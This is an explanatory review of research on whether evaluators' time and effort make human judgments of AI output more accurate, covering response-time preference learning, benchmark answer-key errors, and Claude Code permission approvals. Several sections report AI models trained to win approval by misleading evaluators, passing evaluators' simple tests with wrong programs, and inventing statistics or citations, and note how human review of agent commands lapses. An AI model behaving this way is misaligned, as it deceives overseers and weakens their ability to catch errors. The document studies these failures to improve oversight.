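The calculation also depends on annotators being equally cautious. Suppose two annotators both have a drift of 1, but one has a caution of 1 and the other a caution of 2. Their ratios are 1 and 0.5, so the more cautious annotator's preference seems half as strong. Treating slow choices as weak preferences therefore requires assuming that no annotator is slow because they are more careful than the others.

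Recorded times must also exclude reading and idle time. If everyone in the table spent an extra 0.5 time units reading, the ratios would be 0.32, 0.98 and 1.20. The very strong preference would then look less than four times as strong as the weak one, when it is six times as strong. If reading time increases with the length of the answers, preferences between long answers will also look weaker than they are.

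### Methods tested on simulated times

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* fitted the model to people's choices and response times from three datasets, then used the fitted models to simulate new choices and times. It tested how often an algorithm could find each simulated person's favourite option within a time limit. Adding response times consistently reduced the algorithm's errors, even when the algorithm did not subtract the time people spend taking in the question. But the simulated people followed the model exactly and never got distracted. The researchers warn that response times may be less reliable in crowdsourcing, where people's attention varies.

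The ratio also requires the average response time for each pair of answers, but many projects collect only one judgment per pair. These projects have to estimate the average from other pairs, and any error in it carries over to the estimated preference gap. If the estimated time is 20 per cent too high, the estimated gap is about 17 per cent too low.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training objective that is less sensitive to such errors. With caution set to 1, training minimises the average of

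(choice − (time − t) × r₀ − r × t)²

Here t is the estimated average time for the pair, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the preference gap, and r is the improved estimate. The first estimate can come from choices alone. The term containing r₀ corrects for the difference between the recorded time and the estimated average. If t is 20 per cent too high and r₀ is 10 per cent too low, r is less than 2 per cent too low, because its error depends on the product of the two errors.

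Sawarni and colleagues tested this objective on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images. Training with it recovered preferences more accurately than training on choices alone. However, the Pick-a-Pic test took only the images and prompts from real data. The researchers treated an existing model's scores as the true preferences and simulated both the choices and the response times. Their method protects against a poor estimate of the average response time, but not against choices that are slow for reasons other than a small preference gap.

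Kaufmann and colleagues make weaker assumptions. Their method, ResponseRank, uses only the order of response times within comparable groups, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length, so it never compares a fast reader with a slow one. It ranks the judgments in each group from fastest to slowest, then trains the reward model to predict the annotator's choices and to give larger score gaps to the faster ones. If someone leaves a page open overnight, that judgment only moves to the bottom of the ranking, but the method still wrongly treats it as a weak preference.

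The researchers first tested ResponseRank on simulated annotators in five groups with very different speeds. When the times came from a drift-diffusion model, models trained with ResponseRank predicted 77.7 per cent of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3 per cent for models trained on choices alone. The gain was about four percentage points when the times were less noisy. When the researchers ranked the drift-diffusion times from all five groups together, accuracy fell to 69.9 per cent, which was worse than ignoring time altogether.

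### Annotators with different preferences

Pooling the choices of people who disagree can misrepresent their average preference. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators slightly prefer answer A (a drift of 0.5) and 30 per cent strongly prefer answer B (a drift of −2). The average drift is −0.25, which favours B. But with a caution of 1, about 52 per cent of choices will be for A. Dividing the mean choice by the mean response time gives 0.04, which still favours A.

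*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to recover the average preference gap. The method multiplies each choice by a weight that depends on its response time, with very quick choices counting most. If the model is correct, the average of these weighted choices approaches the average preference gap as the data grow. This works even when annotators are anonymous and each makes only one choice.

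The method allows annotators to differ in their preferences but assumes they are all equally cautious. The researchers estimate this shared level of caution from response times, mainly the fastest ones. In paid annotation, those are the responses most likely to come from people clicking without reading, so a few careless workers could distort the results. Averaging drift across annotators also assumes that drift means the same thing for everyone. An expert may have a higher drift than a novice who cares just as much, in which case the expert's preference would count for more.

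Echenique and colleagues tested the method on real response times, though these came from choices about money rather than judgments of AI answers. In the experiment they used, 98 people made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from all of that person's choices and averaged them, then tried to recover this average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices and their response times, the estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 to the target, where 1 means the two point in the same direction. Estimates from choices alone levelled off only slightly lower, at 0.993 to 0.994.

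Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, use response times to help a model infer a new annotator's preferences from a few examples, without retraining. They prove that a simplified, one-layer transformer can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples, because the average choice changes less and less as preferences get stronger and this kind of model can't correct for that. But response times are not always necessary. Under the same assumptions about how people choose, ordinary logistic regression could recover a new annotator's preferences from enough choices.

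### Real times from people comparing AI answers

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested ResponseRank on real annotation times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared 10,461 pairs of AI answers, with four judgments per pair. They trained reward models on one annotator's choice per pair, using different signals to rank the preferences by strength. They then tested the models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models.

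| Signal of preference strength | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| None (choices only) | 52.6% |
| Random order | 47.7% |
| Response time | 47.2% |
| Strength stated by the annotator | 53.2% |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by real response times was no more useful than ranking in a random order, and both made the reward model worse than training on choices alone. Accuracy on new MultiPref comparisons was also almost the same (72.4 per cent with response times and 72.2 per cent with a random order). The ranking method can't be the whole explanation, because it improved the score by three points when the researchers ranked by agreement instead. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, whereas response times take almost no effort to record.

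In MultiPref, annotators were slightly faster on pairs that produced more agreement, but the typical correlation between time and agreement within an annotator's judgments was only −0.08. Time was much more closely related to text length, with a correlation of 0.47. The recorded times also included rating several aspects of the answers and justifying preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that times may be more informative when annotators only have to choose between answers.

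Carelessness could also explain part of the result. When the researchers ranked all annotators' response times together, accuracy on new MultiPref comparisons was lower than with a random order. They suggest that some consistently fast annotators may have given poor labels, and the method would have treated those labels as strong preferences.

Agreement is an imperfect measure of how strongly any one person feels. Four people agree completely even if each only slightly prefers the same answer, while someone with a strong minority view disagrees with the rest. The weak correlation between agreement and response time therefore doesn't settle whether response times reflect each annotator's own preferences.

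Asking people the same question again is a more direct check. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Choices first rated "slightly better" were less consistent than those rated "much better", so the researchers used only the latter to test their models. The sample is small, but projects could test response times in the same way. Annotators should repeat quick choices more often than slow ones if speed reflects strong preferences, and less often if it reflects carelessness.

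### What annotators do while they decide

PreferRead, a mouse-tracking dataset from de Langis and colleagues, shows why total time is hard to interpret. Annotators reread something in 54 per cent of trials. They went back to the answer they eventually chose in 38.4 per cent, the prompt in 26.1 per cent and the rejected answer in 25.4 per cent. When they reread, they usually finished with the answer they chose, which the researchers interpret as a final check. In about 18 per cent of cases, they went back and forth between the two answers.

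Total time combines checking with indecision, since rereading was associated with agreement and switching back and forth with disagreement. The differences were often small. Annotators who disagreed moved between sections of the text 2.56 times on average, compared with 2.42 for those who agreed, a gap too small to identify individual unreliable labels. The blurred text also slowed some people down, so their timings may not match ordinary annotation.

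The researchers did not find more rereading when the two answers were closer in meaning. People may still reread mainly because the answers are nearly equal in quality, since similar meaning does not imply similar quality. Two answers can say almost the same thing even though one contains a serious error, or take different approaches and be equally helpful.

Annotators also saved time by not finishing the answers. They skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Stopping early makes sense if an answer is clearly bad from the start, but it also means that annotators can agree about an answer none of them finished.

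### Comparing answers and scoring them

How evaluators are asked to judge can matter more than how long they take. In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers alternate between comparing AI-written legal documents of different intended quality and scoring each document against a rubric written by legal experts.

| | Comparing two documents | Scoring with a rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
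| How often the better document came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average correlation with the intended ranking | 0.908 | 0.150 |

The comparisons were quicker and more accurate, although about a third were still wrong. The ranking was far more accurate because it combined about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels in each task.

Yang and colleagues found that documents of different quality received the same number of points on individual rubric criteria about three quarters of the time. Removing the penalties for faults made little difference to the lawyers' results. The extra minutes may have gone into careful scoring, but much of that scoring was on criteria that didn't separate better documents from worse ones.

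These results don't show that quick comparisons are better than slow ones. The researchers acknowledge that comparing may have been faster partly because lawyers used shortcuts, such as favouring longer documents. Rubrics also show where a document gained or lost points, a benefit the table doesn't measure.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found a smaller advantage for comparisons in judgments of aesthetic quality. The correlation between each annotator's ranking and the group's ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 when annotators compared items, and from 0.71 to 0.87 when they rated them one at a time. Annotators used the rating scale very differently. One gave the highest or lowest score to only 10 per cent of items, while another did so for 81 per cent. People who compare two items don't have to decide what counts as a 5, which may be one reason they agree more. The study measured agreement,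 so it can't show which format was more accurate.

### Strong preferences for wrong answers

Even a perfect measure of preference strength would not show whether the preferred answer is correct. If annotators strongly prefer a fluent but wrong answer, their choices and response times will look the same as if the answer were right, just as misleading items look like easy ones in the drift-diffusion model. Collecting more judgments would measure the preference more precisely but would not reveal the mistake.

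Using response times in training could make such mistakes more harmful, because a method that gives the largest score gaps to the fastest choices will also do so when annotators quickly choose a wrong answer. This matters less for questions of taste, such as which of two replies has a friendlier tone, because the goal there is to learn what people prefer. For factual questions, a project team would need to time its annotators on gold items to check whether their quick choices are more accurate than their slow ones.

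## Does effort help when AI output is convincing or beyond the evaluator's skill?

Someone who checks an AI model's answer before use has to decide whether it is right, not whether they like it. More time helps if the evaluator would recognise an error on a closer look. It may not help if spotting the error takes knowledge they lack, or if the model's explanation has persuaded them that nothing is wrong.

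### Checking an AI's suggestions

In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 people in the United States checked figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Every participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and decided whether the statement was correct. The researchers had written the statements themselves to control the errors, which they modelled on real mistakes by language models. Experts had already worked out the correct figures.

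The researchers made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong to test whether first impressions mattered, and found that they didn't. They scored only the other seven suggestions. Four of those were wrong, so accepting everything would have scored 43 per cent and rejecting everything 57 per cent. Participants averaged about 67 per cent.

The total time people spent was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation below 0.04. Right and wrong judgments both took 55 seconds on average. But when the researchers divided participants into four equal groups by total time and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions, slower participants were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions (undercorrection), although they also rejected more right ones (overcorrection).

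Both results can be true. With 2,784 people, even a correlation of 0.04 is statistically distinguishable from zero, but it accounts for less than 0.2 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Very long times from a few people who left a page open could also have hidden a link in the raw times, whereas the grouped analysis places those people in the slowest quarter. The adjustments may matter too, if some groups of people were slower and less accurate for other reasons. The 55-second averages compare judgments rather than people, so they mix easy tables with hard ones. The published results don't show which of these explanations matters most.

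The effects of the two kinds of error on accuracy also partly cancel out. Suppose slower participants rejected five percentage points more of the wrong suggestions and five points more of the right ones. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, their accuracy would rise by only 0.7 points. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the same behaviour would lower accuracy by 4.5 points. Slower checking might still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a needless correction, but a project team can't tell whether it is better without knowing roughly how often the AI is wrong.

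Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictor of performance. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more right ones. Scepticism helps when most suggestions are wrong, but with a more reliable AI, the sceptics might have done worse than the less sceptical half.

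Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half. Others could win a £0.75 bonus on top of their £1.95 payment if they were among the most accurate 10 per cent. The bonus made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or may have thought the bonus was too small or too hard to win.

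### Errors that take knowledge to spot

What people had to notice mattered far more than how long they looked.

| Suggestion | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Wrong: altered digits | 82% |
| Wrong: figure for another year or type of emissions | 77% |
| Wrong: figure broke the rules for what counts | 31% |
| Right: but only under a technical accounting distinction | 21% |

Anyone can find a changed digit by comparing two numbers. In the third row, the suggested number probably looked fine to people who checked it against the table but didn't apply the rules at the bottom of every screen. The last row covers a single table that required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, which the researchers think crowd workers are unlikely to know. Participants did worse than chance on both kinds of item, so these items resemble the misleading ones in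 the drift-diffusion model, where more caution leads to more errors.

*GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) separates effort from ability more cleanly. Its multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry were written to be hard to answer with a search engine. Highly skilled people from other fields spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34 per cent right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among the four options. People who had or were pursuing a PhD in the relevant field got 65 per cent. About two thirds of the non-experts' answers were wrong, even though half an hour on one question would look like strong evidence of care in a project's logs. Their effort may still have helped a little, but nobody tested how they would have done in five minutes.

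Experts can also miss errors if they have too little time. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected very difficult questions from specialists for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of AI models. They offered prizes and kept only questions that leading models had failed. Reviewers with graduate-level training then assessed the questions, but did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

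In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, published an audit titled *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. Using human experts and its own tools, it found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted the answers to 29 per cent (±3.7 points) of the text-only questions in those subjects. One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, that it may not be a gas, and that published lists of the noble gases on Earth leave it out. A reviewer with five minutes could easily confirm that oganesson is extremely rare and move on.

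Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. They put expert disagreement at about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if one dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. Some of the disputed answers may therefore be defensible. But concern about errors persisted, and researchers at Alibaba Group and its Qwen Team (2026) have since produced HLE-Verified, a rechecked version of the exam.

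The question writers had as long as they liked and still got some answers wrong, and the five-minute rule probably let those errors through. Keeping only the questions that models failed would then have raised the share with wrong answers. Suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models correctly answer 80 per cent of the sound ones. The filter keeps 19 sound questions and all 5 faulty ones, unless a model happens to give the same wrong answer, so about 21 per cent of the surviving questions are faulty. Reviewers of such a collection need more time per question than the original error rate would suggest.

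With stronger models, the error may be in the evaluator's own answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a specialist's solution. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access, solved 49 of them. The researchers initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong. When they rechecked these and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case.

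A day of expert work was therefore not enough to guarantee a correct answer key. The specialists could use the disagreements to decide where to look for errors, which was probably more useful than rechecking all 50 solutions from the start. This method misses any problem on which the specialist and the model made the same mistake. That is unlikely when the answer is hard to guess, but somewhat more likely when the specialist used AI to solve the problem, as some did. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) also reports that experts found broken evaluations when they regraded leading physics benchmarks.

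These mistakes matter for any project that uses gold items to test its evaluators. If a tenth of the official answers are wrong, an evaluator who makes no mistakes will score 90 per cent, and one who shares the misconceptions behind the wrong answers may score higher.

### Answers trained to win approval

People can also miss errors they have the skill to find. The best-known experiment on this is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). It used small models far behind today's, so it is better evidence about evaluators than about current AI.

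In one task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They saw the model's choice and its argument before deciding. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write and run their own tests. Participants in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments. The researchers compared the models before and after training them to earn rewards that imitated human approval.

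| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions: human judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions: general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs: passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their overall error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

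More time might still have helped, because the limits were tight. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, so evaluators would have had to read more than 1,200 words a minute to finish one in three minutes. They therefore had to rely partly on the model's argument, which sometimes included invented evidence. The official answers came from people who had no time limit, so the questions could be answered with enough reading.

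When judging programs, evaluators put their effort into a check that the model had been trained to pass. The researchers had noticed that people usually judged a program by running two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest ones. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed every test. The programs also became harder to read, so people relied more on their tests. Running another simple test would mostly have given them false reassurance.

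Later work has weakened the paper's claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When they used a newer model and supplied the full text, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. The original training had also truncated roughly a third of the programming problems.

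Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They consider the risk plausible but think the original experiment exaggerated it. Their criticism is mainly about how the models became misleading. It doesn't change the finding that people who faced the misleading answers worked as hard as before and made more mistakes.

### Approving an agent's requests

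AI agents ask their users for many small judgments in a row. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because most commands are probably safe and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

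A planted error is a better test. Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks, and partway through each session it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this decline in attention "approval fatigue". But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since more than four fifths of testers approved the command even early on. The testers also had none of their own code at risk in the test environment, and may have assumed nothing could go wrong. Testers with long sessions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

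The commands were clearly dangerous, so most professional testers could probably have recognised them if they had read them properly. More effort would probably help here, unlike with the hardest emissions tables or the GPQA questions. A prompt that makes people stop and think might reduce this kind of lapse, though it can't supply missing knowledge. The contrast with the plans suggests that people look harder when a request is rare and concerns what they want done. However, users may reject a plan because it isn't what they had in mind, rather than because they have found a mistake.

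### What can replace longer reading

When reading for longer won't reveal an error, a project can change what the evaluator has to check. Chandra and colleagues did this with answers that were formulas, which are hard to compare because the same expression can take many forms. One problem asked how quickly axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, turn into light inside a material. The researchers specified the axion's mass and speed and the material's properties, so the answer became a pair of numbers that anyone can compare without understanding the physics. The comparison still depends on a correct reference solution, and it doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound.

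When a proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify that each step of the reasoning follows from the ones before. The evaluator then only has to confirm that the formal statement and its definitions express the intended claim, which takes expertise but much less reading. Chandra and colleagues cite two recent results by AI agents that come with formal proofs, one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow and one on percolation, the study of how connections spread through a random network.

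Tests do a similar job for software if they cover more than the model has learned to pass. In the 2024 experiment, the official check ran an average of 34 tests per program, while evaluators ran only a few simple ones of their own. A project could keep some demanding tests out of training and run them automatically, so that its evaluators could look for problems the tests don't cover.

Citations and quotations help only if someone checks them. One evaluator in that experiment accepted a wrong answer because of its statistics, which the model had made up. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can't tell a sourced answer from one that only looks sourced unless someone checks, and that preference labeling usually skips this step because it is expensive. A project could ask evaluators to open a source and mark the sentence that supports the claim, so that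 the time they spend produces evidence someone else can inspect. This catches invented sources more reliably than selective quotation, since a real quotation can still mislead if the surrounding text contradicts it.

AI can also do some of the checking. In Anthropic's study, an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6 per cent. Anthropic had a stake in this result, because it was preparing to make the check the default in its own product. The comparison also leaves out how often the check blocks safe commands, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

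The study compared the automated check with people working alone, so it doesn't show how well people judge when they can see the check's verdict. They might look harder at the commands it flags or stop reading the ones it passes. The participants in *Bias in the Loop* who liked AI most were the most likely to accept its mistakes, which is a reason to measure how the verdict affects people's judgment before relying on them as a second safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

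## Does making evaluators try harder make them more accurate?

Studies in which evaluators choose how hard to work can't show what extra effort would do. Some researchers have instead varied the effort, by raising the reward for a right answer, changing the time available, or making people think about a question before seeing an AI's answer.

### Larger rewards

In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi four kinds of problem that people often get wrong. Students could earn a bonus of $1.30 or $130 for a right answer, depending on their randomly assigned session. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income.

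Students answered four kinds of question. The first was a trick question, such as: if a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, how much does the ball cost? Most people think of 10, but the answer is 5. The second asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, or posed a similar problem about a car accident. The third asked students to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The fourth asked them to estimate a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, after comparing it with an arbitrary number.

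| Problem | Average time, small bonus | Extra time, large bonus | Correct, small bonus | Change in accuracy, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions | 157 seconds | 56 seconds (35%) | 38% | +9.9 points |
| Chances, given as percentages | 303 seconds | 142 seconds (47%) | 11% | −2.7 points |
| Chances, given as counts with a diagram | 369 seconds | 191 seconds (52%) | 25% | +7.5 points |
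| Cards with an abstract rule | 175 seconds | 52 seconds (30%) | 19% | −4.8 points |
| Cards with a rule about drinking age | 106 seconds | 29 seconds (28%) | 59% | +2.8 points |
| Estimates after an arbitrary number | 98 seconds | 24 seconds (24%) | Not scored this way | Arbitrary number had as much influence |

Students spent significantly longer on every kind of problem when the bonus was large, but only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The estimates for the two easier versions are too imprecise to rule out gains of 18 points on the counts or 14 points on the drinking-age rule. For the abstract versions, the data rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points.

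The wording of the problem affected accuracy much more than money did. The two card problems have the same logical structure. In the abstract version, students checked whether every card with an even number on one side was green on the other. In the bar version, they checked whether everyone drinking alcohol in a bar was at least 18. With the small bonus, the share of students who answered correctly was 40 percentage points higher on the bar version, and they took about a minute less.

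The difference between the trick questions and the mammogram problem suggests why. Someone who doubts that the ball costs 10 shillings can check, because the bat would then cost 110 and the total would be 120. In the mammogram problem, 1 per cent of women have cancer, the test detects 80 per cent of cancers, and 9.6 per cent of healthy women also test positive. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so the chance that a woman who tests positive has cancer is about 8 in 103, or 7.8 per cent. A student who doesn't know to compare those two groups can think about the 80 per cent figure for another two minutes without getting closer to the answer.

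Enke and colleagues similarly conclude that people often need "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. Among students offered the same bonus, an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one percentage point more accuracy. The researchers also asked 68 economists and Harvard students to predict the results. On average, the forecasters expected the large bonus to improve performance by about a quarter over the small one, so even people who study incentives may overestimate how much paying evaluators more would help. The much smaller bonus in *Bias in the Loop* made no meaningful difference either.

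These students worked alone on puzzles and could not look anything up. A large reward might improve accuracy more for an evaluator who can spend the extra time running code or reading a source.

### More time and less

*Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016) found that time limits could improve judgments. Crowd workers in the United States and India rated how relevant news articles were to a search topic. The researchers combined several workers' ratings of each article and measured how well the combined ratings agreed with those of trained assessors, correcting for chance agreement.

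| Time to view the article | Agreement, US workers | Agreement, Indian workers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 15 seconds | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Up to 30 seconds | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

A maximum time made little difference. The largest improvement came when the article stayed on the screen for exactly 30 seconds and workers could not move on sooner. Without a time limit, the median judgment took about 13 seconds, and at least three quarters took less than 30. The fixed time therefore made most workers spend longer than they would have chosen. It may have helped by slowing down hasty workers, but it also stopped others from leaving the page open while they did something else.

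The improvement is uncertain because the rows come from separate experiments and the workers may have differed. US workers' agreement was 0.54 with exactly 25 seconds and 0.61 with exactly 30, and that difference is probably too large to be explained by five more seconds of reading.

Very short time limits did make judgments worse. On another set of articles, agreement was 0.52 among US workers who had up to 15 seconds and 0.39 among those who had 3. *Matching Faces Against the Clock* describes a similar result for people deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. They were less accurate with a target of one second, which many struggled to meet, than with two or four seconds. Both results fit the minimum times in the labelling studies.

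Experiments on news headlines give clearer evidence that extra time can help. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, asked about 600 people whether headlines from social media were accurate. Participants first had to answer within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, which made it hard to think. They then judged the same headline again at their own pace. They believed fewer false headlines the second time, but their belief in true ones did not fall. Another group answered only once, without these restrictions. They also believed fewer false headlines than the first group had when rushed, so being asked twice can't explain the whole improvement.

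In the same experiment, extra time did not make Democrats and Republicans more likely to accept headlines that favoured their own side, and people corrected their mistakes whether or not a headline suited their politics. This is evidence against the theory that people use careful thought to defend what they already want to believe.

In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) left out the memory task and varied only the time allowed. They randomly assigned 760 people to judge 32 headlines with either a six-second limit or no limit, and paid them for each correct answer. Accuracy was 69.6 per cent with the limit and 72.7 per cent without it. People without a limit were better at telling true headlines from false ones, not just more likely to call headlines false.

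In these experiments, extra time may have helped people read as well as think. In a pilot study, people took a median of 6.9 seconds to judge a headline, so a six-second limit left many of them little time to do more than read. Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) limited only the reading time in *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*. For two weeks, they sent news items to the phones of 110 people, after using GPT-4 to add false information to some of the items. Participants sometimes had only seven seconds to read an item, but they always had unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5.

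The reading limit raised the average rating of false items by 0.22 points and made no clear difference to true ones. The gap between the ratings of true and false items shrank by about a quarter, from 1.09 points to 0.82. Unlimited time to decide did not make up for the hurried reading, perhaps because people couldn't reconsider details they had missed.

A second look at a headline can also help because people can check it against what they already know. Someone who first believes a false report of a famous person's death may then realise that they would have heard about it elsewhere. A student working on the mammogram problem has no such clue that 80 per cent is wrong. With the news articles, people who could move on early gained little from having 30 seconds instead of 15, perhaps because a quick skim was enough to see what most of the articles were about.

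### Thinking before seeing the AI's answer

Interrupting the habit of accepting AI advice is a more direct approach than offering people more pay or time, which don't control what they think about. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces this idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" make professionals pause before they act.

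*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three such interruptions. Participants identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In the forced-reflection designs, they had to choose for themselves before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. The final analysis included 199 people, each of whom tried two designs. The table covers only meals where the AI was wrong.

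| Result when the AI was wrong | AI advice shown immediately | Forced reflection | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same wrong ingredient as the AI | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient and the best replacement | 3% | 9% | 18% |

Forced reflection reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse than those who had never seen the AI's advice. It also didn't improve their results across all the meals combined. People found the right ingredient 57 per cent of the time with forced reflection and 56 per cent without it, and made the best complete swap 33 per cent of the time with it and 35 per cent without it.

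People caught more of the AI's errors but the overall figures stayed level, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that their accuracy in choosing the ingredient on those meals fell from about 72 to 67 per cent, although a difference that small could be chance. If the drop is real, forced reflection, like the slower checking in *Bias in the Loop*, could lower accuracy when the AI is reliable. With an AI that was right 95 per cent of the time, overall accuracy would fall from about 69 to 65 per cent.

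The three interruptions gave similar results, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting. It also doesn't show how much extra effort people made, because they could wait out a 30-second delay without thinking about the task.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by "need for cognition", meaning how much a person enjoys thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of best complete swaps from 2 to 11 per cent in the half with the higher need for cognition. The rise in the other half, from 3 to about 6 per cent, was not statistically significant. The researchers warn that such designs could widen the gap between the two groups. But both halves became much better at finding the right ingredient (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent), so the evidence for unequal benefits is weaker than it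 appears from the complete swaps alone.

Participants rated the forced-reflection designs as more complex (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale) but no harder to use. On average, they trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less inclined to use the system often, but neither difference was significant. Both differences were significant among participants who enjoyed thinking hard. A project that chose the checking tool its evaluators liked best might therefore reject the one that helped them catch more errors.

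*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) identifies another weakness of these designs, which is that they delay the AI's recommendation but still explain only that recommendation. In the diet experiment, someone who suspected the AI had missed an ingredient got no explanation of the best replacement for it. This may be why people improved much more at finding the ingredient than at completing the swap.

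More recent experiments have tested whether stronger motivation protects people from wrong AI answers. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems similar to the bat-and-ball question. Some could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, compared with having no chatbot, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

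Another of the experiments added a payment for each correct answer and told people after each problem whether they had been right. These changes may have led people to rely somewhat less on the chatbot, but its wrong answers still reduced their accuracy. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice made people less willing to admit they didn't know an answer, even when the researchers rewarded accuracy and the advice was wrong.

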